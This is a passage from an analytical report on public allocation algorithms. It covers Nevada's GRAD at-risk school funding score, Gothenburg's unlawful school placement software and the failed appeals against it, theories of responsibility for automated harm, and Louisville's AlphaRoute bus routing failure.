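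At-risk pupils in those schools gained, but less than their classmates, which fits the example of Kim and Luis. The finding could support either side. Money for the whole school reached more pupils who could use it, but the pupils with the lowest scores may need something more intensive than a whole-school programme.

### Better predictions or more pupils

A state with extra money can improve its predictions or help more people. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) compares these choices using mathematical models and data on long-term unemployment in Germany. It finds that improving a model matters most when the model explains either almost none or almost all of the differences between people. Between those extremes, expanding the number of people a programme can reach often does more to find the worst-off than improving the model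 does.

In a hypothetical example, pupils' real need and predicted need both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.6, and the state funds the 20% of pupils with the highest predicted need. It reaches about 50% of the pupils who are really in the neediest fifth. Improving the model until the correlation is 0.7 would raise that share to about 56%, while keeping the old model and funding 25% of pupils would raise it to about 57%.

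Widening the definition to cover a quarter more pupils and improving the model work almost equally well, so the choice depends on cost. Funding the extra pupils would add about $50 million a year to Nevada's 2024–25 spending, or reduce each payment from $3,294 to about $2,635 if spending stayed the same. A better model might be far cheaper, but no vendor can guarantee that new data will raise the correlation enough. The wider definition also helps pupils just outside the neediest fifth, which a better model does not.

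*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* also warns that officials who dislike the preferences built into a prediction may ignore it. Teachers in Wisconsin could do that, but in Nevada the count automatically determines the payment, so any disagreement has to go to the people who set the formula.

### Precision against stability

Schools need predictable funding to plan, so Tanner and colleagues compared how eligibility changed between 2022/23 and 2023/24 under the GRAD score with how it would have changed under direct certification.

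| | GRAD score | Direct certification |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible pupils in 2022/23 | 63,047 | About 150,000 |
| Lost eligibility because their score or certification changed | 27% | 12% |
| Gained eligibility for the same reason, as a share of the first year's total | 30% | 9% |
| Left the group for any reason | 47% | 28% |
| Net change statewide | −3.6% | −4.0% |
| Net change in Washoe County | −36% | −7% |
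| Net change in Clark County | Almost 0% | −5% |

The statewide totals are about equally stable, because the numbers of pupils leaving and joining the GRAD group were nearly equal. The differences are among pupils and districts, so they would not be visible in the state budget alone. Direct certification was steadier in eight of the 11 districts and charter authorities with figures for both measures, but not in Clark County, which had 85% of the state's at-risk pupils under the GRAD score.

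Any cut-off on a continuous score produces some of this movement, because a pupil just below it needs only a few more days of good attendance to cross. Nevada's cut-off also moves, because the law fixes the size of the group at a fifth. A pupil in Washoe whose record hasn't changed can therefore lose eligibility because pupils in Las Vegas have fallen further behind. Percentage changes can also be large where the group is very small. Lincoln County started with 43 at-risk pupils, so gaining 27 was a rise of 63%.

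Educate Nevada Now calls the result "punishing success", since a pupil who does better with extra help may rise above the cut-off and stop bringing in the money that paid for it. The group quotes staff whose schools had lost money under an earlier Nevada grant with a similar weakness. One principal said parents had asked why the school didn't let its results slide for a year to get the funding back. The GRAD score also gives schools an incentive to do this, though no evidence suggests that any have.

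The figures don't show how many of the 16,984 pupils who lost eligibility through score changes had improved because of the extra help. Some may have, but others had probably had an unusually bad year and would have recovered anyway, and some may have lost their place only because the cut-off moved. Another 19,055 pupils gained eligibility through score changes, which the group plays down when it complains that 17,000 pupils lost support.

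The delay between the count and the payment weakens the case for identifying individual pupils precisely. The pupils counted in 2022/23 determined the money for 2023/24, and by the next count 47% of them were no longer in the group, including 10,428 who had left the state's public schools altogether. A district that tries to spend the money on the pupils who brought it in will find that many have left the group. Most of the value of identifying individuals is then lost, and the score serves mainly as an estimate of a district's level of need, which a steadier measure might provide equally well.

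### What Washoe County lost

Washoe County, which includes Reno, had 5,057 eligible pupils in the first count and 1,833 fewer in the second. At the fiscal 2025 rate of $3,294 per pupil, funding for those 1,833 pupils would have been about $6.04 million. The county's actual payment fell by about $5.05 million, from $15.41 million to $10.37 million. The drop was smaller because the department's payment count fell by only 1,765 pupils and the amount per pupil rose by about $157 that year. If a teacher costs $100,000 a year in pay and benefits, $5 million would pay for 50 teachers.

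Score changes accounted for a net loss of 981 pupils, and pupils moving or switching to another type of funding accounted for the other 852. Nobody has explained the loss of 981. Washoe's pupils may have improved, pupils elsewhere may have fallen behind, or schools may have recorded something differently. Clark County gained a net 3,529 pupils from score changes in the same year, so the lowest fifth shifted toward the south of the state.

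The choice of measure affects Washoe's share even more than the yearly swings do. The county had 8% of the state's eligible pupils in the first count and 5% in the second. Under direct certification, it would have had about 10% in both years. If the state had used direct certification to divide the same $200 million in 2024–25, Washoe would have received roughly $20 million, about twice its actual payment, and other districts would have received less.

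Averaging counts over two years would have softened the fall without changing the measure. If Nevada had paid Washoe for the average of its 2023–24 and 2024–25 counts, the district would have had money for about 4,030 pupils in the second year, a drop of 18% instead of 36%. But the state would have paid for nearly 900 pupils who no longer qualified, and districts with rising numbers would have waited longer for their money.

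Clark County's later experience shows the limits of two years of data. Its count hardly changed in WestEd's comparison, but CCSD's *2025-26 School Budgets* (2025) reports that eligibility changes left the district with $36 million less in at-risk money in 2025–26 than it had projected. At the fiscal 2025 rate, that amount would fund about 11,000 pupils. Educate Nevada Now calls this a $36 million loss, but the district was comparing the payment with its own forecast, so the drop from the previous year may have been smaller or larger.

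### An accuracy that WestEd assumed

WestEd's central claim in favour of the GRAD score is that it is more precise than broad categories, "assuming Infinite Campus's algorithm accurately identifies a student's risk". Tanner and colleagues did not test this assumption. They found that at-risk pupils have lower marks and are more likely to be poor, in foster care or in special education, but these differences are unsurprising because the algorithm uses academic performance and economic circumstances as inputs.

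The missing test is fairly simple and could start with pupils who were in eleventh grade in October 2022. They were due to graduate in 2024, more than a year before WestEd published its report. Comparing their actual graduation rates with the predicted ones would show whether the scores were well calibrated. The state could then check whether direct certification, test results or a short list of both would have found as many of the pupils who didn't graduate as the scores did. Results for younger pupils would take longer, and a score that works well in eleventh grade may work badly in third grade.

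Extra money complicates the test slightly. If a district uses its funding well, some pupils with low scores will graduate, making the predictions look too pessimistic. Using scores from October 2022 reduces this problem because the state had not yet begun to allocate funding by them, although some of the pupils attended schools that received at-risk money the following year.

A test would also need the scores, but not the secret formula that produces them. The Commission, however, wants to see more than the scores. When WestEd presented its findings in November 2025, the higher rate for boys led members to discuss whether a proprietary algorithm should include gender as a factor and whether that was legal and ethical.

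### The review of the formula

According to the Nevada Department of Education's *Pupil-Centered Funding Plan At-Risk Definition Overview* (2024), members of Nevada's Board heard in an October 2020 presentation that Infinite Campus's method "lacks transparency". The same presentation recommended a definition of at-risk pupils that included GRAD scores. The state began using the scores to allocate funding almost three years later, and in December 2024 the Board asked for a fuller analysis of which pupils the scores identified.

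A subcommittee of the Board spent 2025 looking for another measure of need. In June it learned that 187,108 pupils, or 40.4%, were directly certified (Nevada State Board of Education, *"At-Risk" Subcommittee Meeting*, 2025). The subcommittee could recommend a new measure, but the law still required it to identify a fifth of pupils. Amanda Morgan of Educate Nevada Now, who had helped draft that year's education law, said that legislators had removed this requirement from the bill and then put it back. They had already approved a budget with a fixed weight, and adding pupils would have diluted that weight.

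In August the subcommittee considered four alternatives that combined direct certification with low test scores. These would have selected about 10% to 20% of the 120,000 directly certified pupils, or roughly 12,000 to 24,000. According to minutes of the Nevada State Board of Education, the members wanted a stable and transparent measure and expressed concern about having relied on the GRAD score. But a group that small could be even less stable, and the consultants warned that selecting only the extremes leads to volatility. Test scores are also missing for pupils in grades that don't take the tests.

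By October the subcommittee was debating whether, by a fifth, the law meant 20% of all pupils or the pupils with the lowest 20% of test scores. A state lawyer read out the definition, which the state had been using to pay schools for more than two years, and advised that the Board had discretion over the criteria. The subcommittee then ordered more data, including a year from before the pandemic, and one member asked for the files to be public, according to the Nevada State Board of Education's minutes.

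WestEd's report came out the same month. The Commission on School Funding, which advises on the formula, heard the findings in November and asked for several years of data, a smoothing method and another look at whether the cut-off should be adjustable. It also asked for a stable index with fewer variables that could match the GRAD score's accuracy and be easier to understand. Such an index would be a good compromise if it worked, but someone would first have to measure how accurate the GRAD score is.

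In December, consultants told the Commission that most other states define at-risk pupils mainly by family poverty, and that 25 states let a pupil receive several funding weights at once (Nevada Commission on School Funding, 2025). In February 2026 the Commission voted to support combining weights in Nevada, excluding special education, if new money became available. A full version would cost roughly $200 million (Nevada Commission on School Funding, *Minutes Summary*, 2026). It would help the low-scoring English learners who currently receive no at-risk funding, but it would not make the risk score more stable.

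Members of the Nevada Commission on School Funding voted in April 2026 to count pupils in the current year rather than the year before, and to use the same count day for the base amount and the extra weights. This would remove much of the delay between a pupil's score and the money. They also wanted the state to protect districts from enrolment losses above 3%, though a district like Washoe could lose a third of its at-risk pupils with hardly any change in enrolment. The at-risk working group had no proposals yet because it was waiting for data on the effects of the existing money, due in June or July (*Meeting Minutes*, 2026).

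Nevada had not adopted a new definition by June 2026, as far as the records of the Board and the Commission show. In May, the at-risk fifth was one of four possible subjects for the single bill the Commission may request, according to the Nevada Commission on School Funding's *Bill Draft Request* (2026). The 2026 text of the statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Nevada § 387.1211*, still contains this limit. The Board could replace the GRAD score within that limit, but only the legislature can change the limit, and its next regular session is in 2027.

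The review had therefore taken ten months to produce an analysis, and after at least 18 months it had not changed the formula, though districts had to keep setting budgets. The delay was partly justified because the first alternatives covered far fewer pupils and a hasty replacement could have repeated what happened in Washoe. But the state could have adopted a temporary smoothing rule while it looked for a better measure.

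An appeal would have been quicker and exposed different faults. Educate Nevada Now describes a principal who had worked hard to keep a homeless pupil on track, then found that the pupil wasn't eligible for the funding. If the school could appeal, a reviewer might discover that nobody had recorded the pupil's homelessness and correct the record, and the school would receive $3,294. If the record was already correct, the reviewer would have to accept the score.

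WestEd had two years of statewide records and could recalculate eligibility under a different rule. It could therefore see that 27% of eligible pupils had lost their status through score changes in a year, and that Washoe's count would have fallen by 7% under another measure. Neither fact would appear in that pupil's file. WestEd could also see that about a quarter of the pupils who now count as at risk would not qualify under direct certification, though the homeless pupil probably would, as Educate Nevada Now says.

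## Why individual appeals failed in Gothenburg's school placements

Families in Gothenburg, Sweden, had a right to appeal against a school placement. In spring 2020 the city used software to allocate places to about 12,000 pupils, and the software measured distance in a way the law did not allow. Families lodged about 875 appeals, and the city moved some of the children, but no court ever examined the software. Hundreds of other children spent all of lower secondary school, grades seven to nine, at schools they would not have been assigned if the software had measured distance lawfully.

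Charlotta Kronblad, a former lawyer who studies digital transformation at the University of Gothenburg, gives the fullest account in a chapter of *Algorithmic Rule* (Vinge and Fjaestad, 2025). She has a personal stake in the case because the software placed her son and she sued the city, but the city's own statements and reviews confirm much of what she reports.

### The placements of April 2020

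Under Sweden's Education Act, children should get the school their parents choose unless this would keep another child from a place near home. A city that ranks children by distance must use the walking or cycling distance. Gothenburg's own rules also used that distance. Pupils were entitled to a school within about 2 km of home in the youngest classes, 4 km in grades 4 to 6, and 8 km in grades 7 to 9, according to the city's press release *Nya beslut om skolplaceringar i grundskolan* (Göteborgs Stad, 2020).

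Administrators had previously allocated places by hand, using spreadsheets. The new software was an optimiser that looked for the lowest total distance. In an article for FEPS (2025), the political foundation that published the book, Kronblad writes that the city had set the software to consider only straight-line distances. A large river divides Gothenburg, so a school on the opposite bank can be close on the map but an hour away in practice. The city's auditors later reached a milder conclusion than Kronblad's, that the system had not taken enough account of parents' choices.

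The city posted the results at four in the afternoon on 30 April, just before a long weekend. The software had assigned about 100 children from Majorna, a central district, to Lindholmen across the river, a journey by tram, bus and boat. The pupils in Kronblad's son's class were assigned to eight different schools, and four children from the same block were assigned to four. These parents first assumed that only their school had a problem. They discovered the pattern by phoning one another, because each family's decision showed only its own child's result.

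On 20 May 2020, Gothenburg apologised. By the city's preliminary count, 13% of the children whose parents had named schools got none of them, compared with 4% the year before. Parents could now name five schools instead of three, which should have made it easier to get at least one. The city had also received about 2,500 transfer requests.

The city then looked for pupils whose school was too far away, even if their parents hadn't appealed, and offered them a place closer to home. It promised that no child would lose a place as a result. By July it had made about 500 of these new decisions, some of them for pupils who had other grounds for a new place, according to *Grundskoleförvaltningen är klar med ansökningar om skolbyten* (Göteborgs Stad, 2020). It also decided about 2,100 transfer requests, some from families who wanted to change schools for unrelated reasons. It offered places to about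 500 of these pupils and refused about 1,600, in many cases because the school they wanted was full.

### How many children were in the wrong school

Published figures for the number of children affected differ because they measure different things.

| Number of pupils | What it measures |
|---|---|
| About 12,000 | Everyone in the 2020 allocation |
| About 1,400 | Pupils whose parents named schools and got none of them, calculated from the city's 13% |
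| Over 1,000 | Pupils whom lawfully coded software would have placed elsewhere |
| About 500 | Pupils to whom the city offered a new place because the first was too far away or they had another right to one |
| About 700 | Pupils who stayed at the wrong school throughout lower secondary |

The figure of over 1,000 comes from Stockholm School of Economics' *Tech seminar* (2022), a notice of a talk by Kronblad, and the figure of 700 comes from her article for FEPS. Subtracting the 500 corrections from the 1,000 errors does not give the number of errors left uncorrected, because the corrections covered younger children too. The city also chose which placements to correct mainly by distance from home, without working out where lawful software would have placed anyone. The 1,400 also include pupils who would have been disappointed even under a lawful system, because popular schools fill up.

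Neither source explains how Kronblad counted the wrong placements. She notes that many different sets of placements could have been lawful, so the number of wrong placements depends on which set she compared them with. At one point her chapter refers to thousands of misplaced children, which is hard to reconcile with her other figures. The evidence firmly supports a number in the hundreds, but not an exact total.

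### How one error displaces the next pupil

In an invented example, Elsa, Omar and Lina are about to start grade seven. Elsa lives on the south bank of a river, near Hill School. Omar and Lina live on the north bank, where Harbour, Mill and Forest schools are. Each school has one place left. Elsa's parents choose Hill, Omar's choose Harbour and Lina's choose Mill.

| Pupil | Lawful place | Straight line | On foot | Software's place | Straight line | On foot |
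|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsa | Hill | 4.0 km | 4.5 km | Harbour | 0.8 km | 9.0 km |
| Omar | Harbour | 1.0 km | 1.2 km | Mill | 1.5 km | 1.8 km |
| Lina | Mill | 2.0 km | 2.4 km | Forest | 4.0 km | 4.8 km |
| Total | | 7.0 km | 8.1 km | | 6.3 km | 15.6 km |

The software chooses the arrangement on the right because its total straight-line distance is lower. But the children have almost twice as far to walk, and none of them gets the school their parents chose.

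Elsa would probably win an appeal, because a nine-kilometre walk breaks the city's eight-kilometre rule. But Omar's walk to Mill is short, so a reviewer of his appeal would have to measure Elsa's walk to Harbour to find out that he should have had her place.

Lina would lose her appeal. Omar got the place she wanted at Mill, and he lives closer to it than she does, both in a straight line and on foot. Her walk to Forest is well within the limit. A careful reviewer could check every address and distance in her file and find no mistake, although she would have got a place at Mill if the software had measured Elsa's route correctly. Kronblad notes that a placement may depend on another faulty decision "five steps down the chain".

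Displacement is not a fault in itself, since deferred acceptance depends on it. Here it is unfair because a wrong measurement started the chain.

Elsa's successful appeal doesn't help Omar or Lina either. She moves to Hill and leaves an empty place at Harbour, but Omar stays at Mill unless someone offers him that place, and Lina can't move to Mill until he leaves. The city might instead give the Harbour place to another family that has applied for a transfer. To help Lina alone, a reviewer would have to add an extra pupil at Mill or remove Omar, who is a victim of the same error.

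### The lawsuit and the auditors' report

Kronblad sued the city in May 2020. She asked the Gothenburg Administrative Court to review the legality of the whole process and the code behind it, rather than to give her son a different school. She did this because a ruling that the code was unlawful would have forced the city to allocate all the places again.

She argued that the software had made the decisions itself. Until parliament changed the law in July 2022, Swedish municipalities could use software to support decisions but not to make them. She also argued that the city had disregarded parents' choices and measured distance in a straight line, and that the resulting errors had spread across the city.

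She didn't have the code. She had sent the city about 20 emails asking for it, but the city neither supplied it nor formally refused, so she had no refusal to challenge. Instead she used reverse engineering, which means working out a program's rules from its results. In the invented example, a straight-line rule could put Elsa, who lives nine kilometres from Harbour, ahead of Omar, who lives 1.2 kilometres from it, but a rule based on walking distance could not. Hundreds of real placements with the same pattern would make a straight-line rule very likely, but they would not show whether a computer or an official had applied it.

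The city replied that the system had only supported its staff's decisions and that the city had done its best to respect parents' choices. According to Kronblad, it submitted no evidence for this. The court ruled that she had to disprove the city's claims and prove that software, not "municipal delegates", had made the decisions. It found her analysis of the results insufficient but didn't ask the city for the code. Kronblad says the court could have requested it under its duty to investigate. The court could also have shifted the burden of proof, as Swedish courts sometimes do when only one side can access the evidence.

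The administrative court of appeal refused to take the case, and she turned to the Supreme Administrative Court. While she waited, the city's auditors published their report. They gave their most serious grade of criticism to the committee of politicians responsible for schools, according to *Stadsrevisionens granskning av verksamhetsåret 2020 avslutad* (Göteborgs Stad, 2021).

Kronblad reports that the auditors confirmed the use of straight-line distances and found that the software had wrong addresses for some schools. The school authority had ignored warnings about the distances from head teachers and the software's developers. Staff had made only a few spot checks before publishing the results. Placements that went against parents' wishes should have gone to a supervisor but didn't, so the person who formally made those decisions never saw them.

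That last finding undermined the city's defence, since a person can't decide a case they haven't seen. Kronblad sent the report to the Supreme Administrative Court, which still declined to hear her case and gave no specific reasons. The auditors found the systematic error, but they had no power to change a child's placement, and their report appeared in March 2021, well into the school year.

### How the program became harder to examine

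Kronblad, Anna Essén and Magnus Mähring developed a general explanation from this case in a 2024 paper. The paper's central idea, according to *When justice is blind to algorithms*, a summary by the Swedish research centre SCDI, is "organizational ignoring". People in an organisation disregard information that is inconvenient or doesn't fit their view of the world, and when many do so, the organisation loses sight of what it is doing.

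Gothenburg's school authority dismissed the software company's warning. It then chose not to review the placements before sending them out, partly because it worried that administrators would be tempted to change individual results. Afterwards it did not tell families that it had used an algorithm, gave the responsible politicians an inadequate account, and did not release the code. Parents who didn't know about the software couldn't ask for the code. The courts applied rules of evidence designed for decisions made on paper and did not examine the program, so judges had only the city's description of it.

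The program was simple and involved no machine learning. The researchers compare it to a white box that officials had wrapped in black paper.

The three researchers' explanation fits the sequence of events well, but it covers very different conduct. An official who ignores a developer's warning has made a mistake, while a judge who asks a claimant to prove her case is following a normal rule, even if it worked badly here. One of the researchers was also the claimant, and a single case can't show how common the pattern is.

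The authority's worry about tampering was also reasonable. An outside review commissioned by the city found that parents, managers and politicians had put improper pressure on the staff who handled placements, according to *Extern granskning av arbetet med skolval och skolplaceringar är klar* (Göteborgs Stad, 2020). In the sample of cases it checked, the review found no pupil who had gained a place this way. But the authority could have prevented tampering and still checked the results before publishing them. Someone with no power to change placements could have counted the pupils whose walking route was over the limit, which would have revealed the fault before any family received a decision.

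### Whether this was ordinary bad administration

The Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank in London, blames the council rather than the algorithm. In *This is a complaint about bureaucratic smokeblowing, not AI*, a reply to an article by Kronblad, the institute argues that the council had failed to account for the river in its software.

The outside review supports this view. It found several problems that don't depend on an algorithm. Placements and transfers had separate management, and instructions changed during the work, so staff didn't treat all cases equally. Staff disagreed about how far they could consider a child's special circumstances. They also had no case-handling system, so they risked missing important information or changing decisions without good grounds.

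The city's remedies, set out in its action plan *Skolval 2020* (Göteborgs Stad, 2020), included a reorganisation, better planning of places and rules that followed the Education Act more closely. The next year, only 5% of pupils whose parents had named schools got none of them, according to *Beslut om skolplacering i förskoleklass och grundskola* (Göteborgs Stad, 2021). The city partly credited new places in crowded areas. It also had fewer pupils to place, about 10,200, and a smaller share of parents named any schools, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from correcting the software.

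If a clerk measured distances on a map with a ruler instead of using the program, Elsa, Omar and Lina would get the same places, and Lina would lose her appeal for the same reason. The chain of displacement therefore comes from allocating scarce places together, not from using a program.

The two cases might go differently in court, because a judge could ask the clerk how he had measured, whereas only the city could open the software's settings. But public bodies often hold the only evidence of how they reached a decision, and ordinary law can deal with that. Kronblad cites a 2024 Supreme Administrative Court ruling as an example of judges requiring a municipality to account for the information behind a decision.

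A special rule for algorithms may even have made the case harder for the woman who brought it. Because the law treated decisions by software differently from decisions by officials, the court asked which had made the placements, and she couldn't prove it. Measuring distances in a straight line was unlawful whether software or an official did it.

The Adam Smith Institute is therefore right about the cause, but that doesn't make existing law adequate. The city had admitted its failure by 20 May, yet hundreds of children stayed in placements that neither appeals nor the courts corrected. The case supports changing how people can challenge any large allocation, including one that officials make by hand.

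### What other remedies would have changed

In a November 2020 consultation response to the Swedish government, the City of Gothenburg supported having an authority check a school system's selection criteria in advance, instead of having the national appeals board review placements afterwards (Göteborgs Stad, 2020). It also supported a proposal to let parents appeal only when a school refuses a place on organisational or financial grounds.

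Checking the criteria would probably not have prevented what happened in 2020. The city's rule already required the walking or cycling route, so anyone who read it would have approved it. The software didn't follow the rule, and finding that fault required testing the software with real addresses.

A collective challenge lets one case settle the question for everyone affected, including families who didn't appeal. Kronblad's lawsuit already had this aim, so a new right to sue as a group would not have been enough to win it. A group could have shared the work of collecting placements and the cost of an expert, which would have strengthened her reverse engineering. But the families in the group would have wanted different things. Most children had been placed in a school their parents had chosen, some of them only because of the error. A ruling that cancelled every placement would have put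 those places at risk.

Reversing the burden of proof would have helped Kronblad more, because the city would have had to show that people had made the decisions and that the software measured distance lawfully. To show that people had decided, it would have had to explain why the official responsible hadn't seen the placements. The software's own settings would have been evidence against the claim that it measured distance lawfully. The main drawback is that any disappointed parent could make the city defend its whole system in court, every year. A court could limit this by shifting the burden only after a parent produces some evidence of a general fault, such as a list of pupils sent across the river while nearby schools took children from further away. Kronblad's list of placements might well have met that standard.

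Compulsory disclosure could have exposed the errors sooner, without a trial. Italian courts gave a teachers' union access to source code, but in Gothenburg a plain statement of how the software measured distance would have been enough to expose the main error. Finding the incorrect school addresses would also have required the data, and publishing a list of 12,000 children's homes and chosen schools would invade their privacy. An independent expert could examine the full data and publish only the findings. Kronblad warns against relying on disclosure alone, since it leaves families to interpret a complex system by themselves.

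These three remedies can change a child's placement only if somebody also reruns the allocation with the correct distances. Only a rerun would find Lina's case, because it starts from everyone's addresses instead of her file. The city told the government that it had carried out five large reruns in spring 2020, and countless smaller ones, as circumstances changed, so one more before 30 April would have taken little work beyond correcting the distances and addresses.

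After that date, rerunning the placements from scratch would have taken places away from children who wanted to keep them. The city could have avoided this by guaranteeing every child their current place and using the rerun only to find moves that families would welcome. Elsa could then move to the empty place at Hill, Omar could take hers at Harbour, and Lina could take his at Mill, which would suit all three.

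To keep the guarantee, though, the city may have to pay for extra places. Suppose the software had given Hill's last place to Hugo, who has no right to it but likes the school. Elsa then couldn't move, so Omar and Lina couldn't either. One extra place at Hill would let all three children move, so the city would need a rerun to work out where extra places would help most.

Time was also short. In July the city gave families four weeks to answer its offers because of the summer holidays. If it had waited for Elsa's answer before writing to Omar, and for his before writing to Lina, the last reply could have arrived 12 weeks after the first offer, when the school year had already begun. The city could have saved most of that time by working out the whole chain from the school lists parents had already submitted, then asking all three families at once whether they accepted.

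Going to court would have taken even longer. Kronblad sued in May, and by December two courts had turned her down without examining the code. Even if she had won by then, the children would already have settled into their new classes, and correcting their placements would have meant changing schools again.

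## Who answers for a harmful allocation

In Gothenburg, the city apologised for its school placements and its auditors criticised the politicians in charge, yet hundreds of children stayed at the wrong school. Whether the city took responsibility depends on the sense of the word, which can mean having caused the harm, deserving blame for it, having to explain it, or having to repair it.

The person who causes a harmful allocation, the person who deserves blame for it, and those who must explain it or put it right can all be different. A clerk who types 6 instead of 16 causes a pupil to lose a place, but she may deserve little blame if she had 4,000 marks to enter that day. Her manager may have to explain the mistake to an appeal panel, and the school may have to find the pupil a seat. Accountability, as Bovens uses the term, starts with the manager's explanation.

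### One funding error and six excuses

Suppose a ministry pays districts €2,000 for every pupil whose dropout risk, as scored by a vendor's software, is above a threshold. The vendor updates the software, and the new version treats a blank attendance record as full attendance. One district leaves the record blank for pupils who arrive mid-year until their old schools send the figures. As a result, 150 high-risk pupils fall below the threshold and the district loses €300,000, which would have paid for six teachers.

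| Who | What they knew | What they could change | Whom they can point to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | The law allowed no corrections after the payment date | The law | The ministry, which ran the scheme |
| Ministry | The vendor had updated the software | Whether to test the update before paying | The vendor, which didn't mention the change |
| Vendor | Blank records now counted as full attendance | The code | The district, which sent incomplete records |
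| District | It had sent 150 blank records | The records | The vendor, whose software accepted them |
| School | The pupils had missed weeks of lessons | Its own attendance entries | The district, which never showed it the scores |
| Reviewer | The district's count had fallen by 12% | Whether to hold back the payment | The ministry, which told reviewers to query only falls above 15% |

Every excuse in the table is true. Nobody could foresee the loss, because nobody knew both that the district had sent blanks and that blanks counted as full attendance. But the ministry could have run last year's records through the old and new versions and compared the results, which might have taken a day.

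### Many hands, responsibility gaps and crumple zones

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to judge each person by what they contributed, and by whether ignorance or compulsion excuses it. He rejected simply blaming whoever is at the top, because that ignores what the person knew and could do, and he rejected blaming the whole organisation because that holds no individual responsible.

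By that standard, the school in the example deserves almost no blame. The reviewer has a partial excuse because she followed an instruction, though she could have asked about the 12% fall. The ministry official who skipped the test has the weakest excuse, since a day's work would have been enough to find out what the official didn't know. Thompson's approach produces sensible results here, but only because the table lists what everyone knew. In real cases, people often have to reconstruct who knew what from memory.

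In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* and added three more obstacles: people accept bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software while refusing liability for it. One of her remedies was strict liability, which makes a producer pay for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. This would get the district its money without a long argument about blame, but the parties might still argue about what counts as a defect. For example, treating a blank as full attendance is a reasonable design if schools normally record only absences.

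Andreas Matthias went further in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), arguing that when a machine keeps learning after its release, neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do, so nobody has enough control to be fairly blamed. The invented error doesn't fit this, because a programmer wrote the rule about blanks. It would come closer if a model had learned from old data that pupils with blank records usually graduate.

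Critics argue that even machines that learn don't have to create a gap in responsibility. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), the philosopher Deborah Johnson argues that people decide whether to release and use machines they can't fully predict, and can answer for that decision. This is convincing for school funding, where a ministry can inspect a list of payments before it sends the money. Some faults may still be so rare that careful testing misses them, and then perhaps nobody deserves blame. Even then, somebody can have a duty to explain the loss and compensate the district, which could then keep paying its teachers.

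In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can be wrongly blamed for its failure, which protects the reputation of the technology. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447.

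The reviewer in the example is in this position, because her name is on the payment but she had no access to individual records. The person closest to a failure can still deserve blame, as she would if the count had fallen by 40% and she had signed anyway. But weak forms of human review warrant distrust, because a reviewer with two minutes per file may be more useful to the ministry as someone to blame than as a check on the software.

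### Jefferson County's bus routes

Jefferson County Public Schools, which includes Louisville, is the largest district in Kentucky. It was short of bus drivers, so in 2021 it hired the company AlphaRoute to redesign school start times and bus routes with an optimiser. The new routes began on 9 August 2023, the first day of school. The last pupil got home at 10 p.m., and the district cancelled six days of classes, according to *A District’s Bus ‘Disaster’ Highlights a Nationwide Driver Shortage* (Blad, 2023).

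The district paid Prismatic Services, a consulting firm, $224,000 to find out what had gone wrong. The firm's report, *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities*, found that 68% of the bus arrivals recorded by GPS that morning came after the school's starting bell. Some of these may be false readings, because the district hadn't set up the system properly.

The district had hired AlphaRoute without competitive bidding, saying no other company could do the work. AlphaRoute wrote the letters used to justify this. Prismatic Services found no sign that staff had checked references, although Cincinnati and Columbus, both within a day's drive, had reportedly had trouble with AlphaRoute's work. The first contract was for $509,167, and later agreements brought the total to $858,167. One of the later agreements, listed in the school board's papers as a "data privacy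 agreement", covered the work on start times for 2023 and gave no date for delivering the final routes.

Before designing the schedule, AlphaRoute asked how long a bus needs at each stop. The district answered "60?" seconds, plus "10?" for each pupil. AlphaRoute then changed these figures to 30 and 5 in its notes. On a run with 15 stops and 45 pupils, boarding takes 22.5 minutes using the district's figures and just over 11 using AlphaRoute's. If the district's guesses were right, a bus with three such runs would be about 34 minutes behind by the end of the morning.

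The question marks suggest that whoever filled in the form wasn't sure. The transport department could have helped, but senior managers left it out of the planning and turned down its director's request to take part. The district had ended the previous year with 731 routes, and staff expected a new school choice plan to add at least 100 more, with only about 550 drivers available. Senior managers kept these estimates from the elected school board, which approved the choice plan and then the new start times.

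AlphaRoute's chief executive, John Hanlon, gave Louisville Public Media (2024) a different account. He said that in May the company delivered what it intended as the final routes, and that the district then asked for a new version using data it didn't supply until mid-June. Emails show that the district sent data for a "final scenario" on 13 June. AlphaRoute also said that after it delivered the new routes in July, district staff added about 5,000 stops without allowing for the extra time. The superintendent, Marty Pollio, at first blamed the added stops too.

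Prismatic Services concluded that staff had to add stops because the routes left pupils out. It estimated that 3,000 of the added stops were for pupils whom the district had allowed to stay at their old schools, 1,250 were for pupils with a stop only in the morning or only in the afternoon, and about 770 were for other faults. These estimates add up to almost exactly the number of stops added. But Hanlon says that fewer than 100 pupils lacked a stop, and neither the company nor the district could say why staff had added each stop. The routes could also have left pupils out because the district's data were incomplete, so the estimates don't show how much of the failure AlphaRoute caused.

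AlphaRoute also calls the auditor, Prismatic Services, a competitor. Prismatic replies that it sells neither algorithms nor routing software, but it does advise districts on bus routes, and after its presentation several board members wanted its help with the next year's routes. Its opinions on good routing therefore deserve some caution. Its findings about the contracts and the changed boarding times are stronger because they rest on documents.

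Thompson's test counts against the district's leaders, because they knew the new bus routes had problems and had the power to delay them. School principals had reported problems to their superiors. One group pointed out that some buses wouldn't arrive until an hour after lessons ended, and head office in effect told them to wait and see what happened on the first day. Several days before term, leaders had a list of more than 70 schools where they expected buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late.

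Elish's idea fits the transport department better. When the plan failed, some district staff suspected the department of sabotage. Its coordinators could not see the final routes until mid-July, and then worked 35 days in a row trying to fix them.

In October 2023 the district moved its chief operations officer to another job, but Louisville Public Media (2023) could not establish whether this was because of the buses. Board members continued to support Pollio. The following April they voted to cut buses to magnet schools, which offer special programmes and draw pupils from across the district. Part of the burden of fixing the problem therefore fell on children who had not caused it. WDRB reported that two parents sued over the cuts and that the court dismissed the case the next January, after the district had worked to restore some of the buses.

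### England's exam grades in 2020

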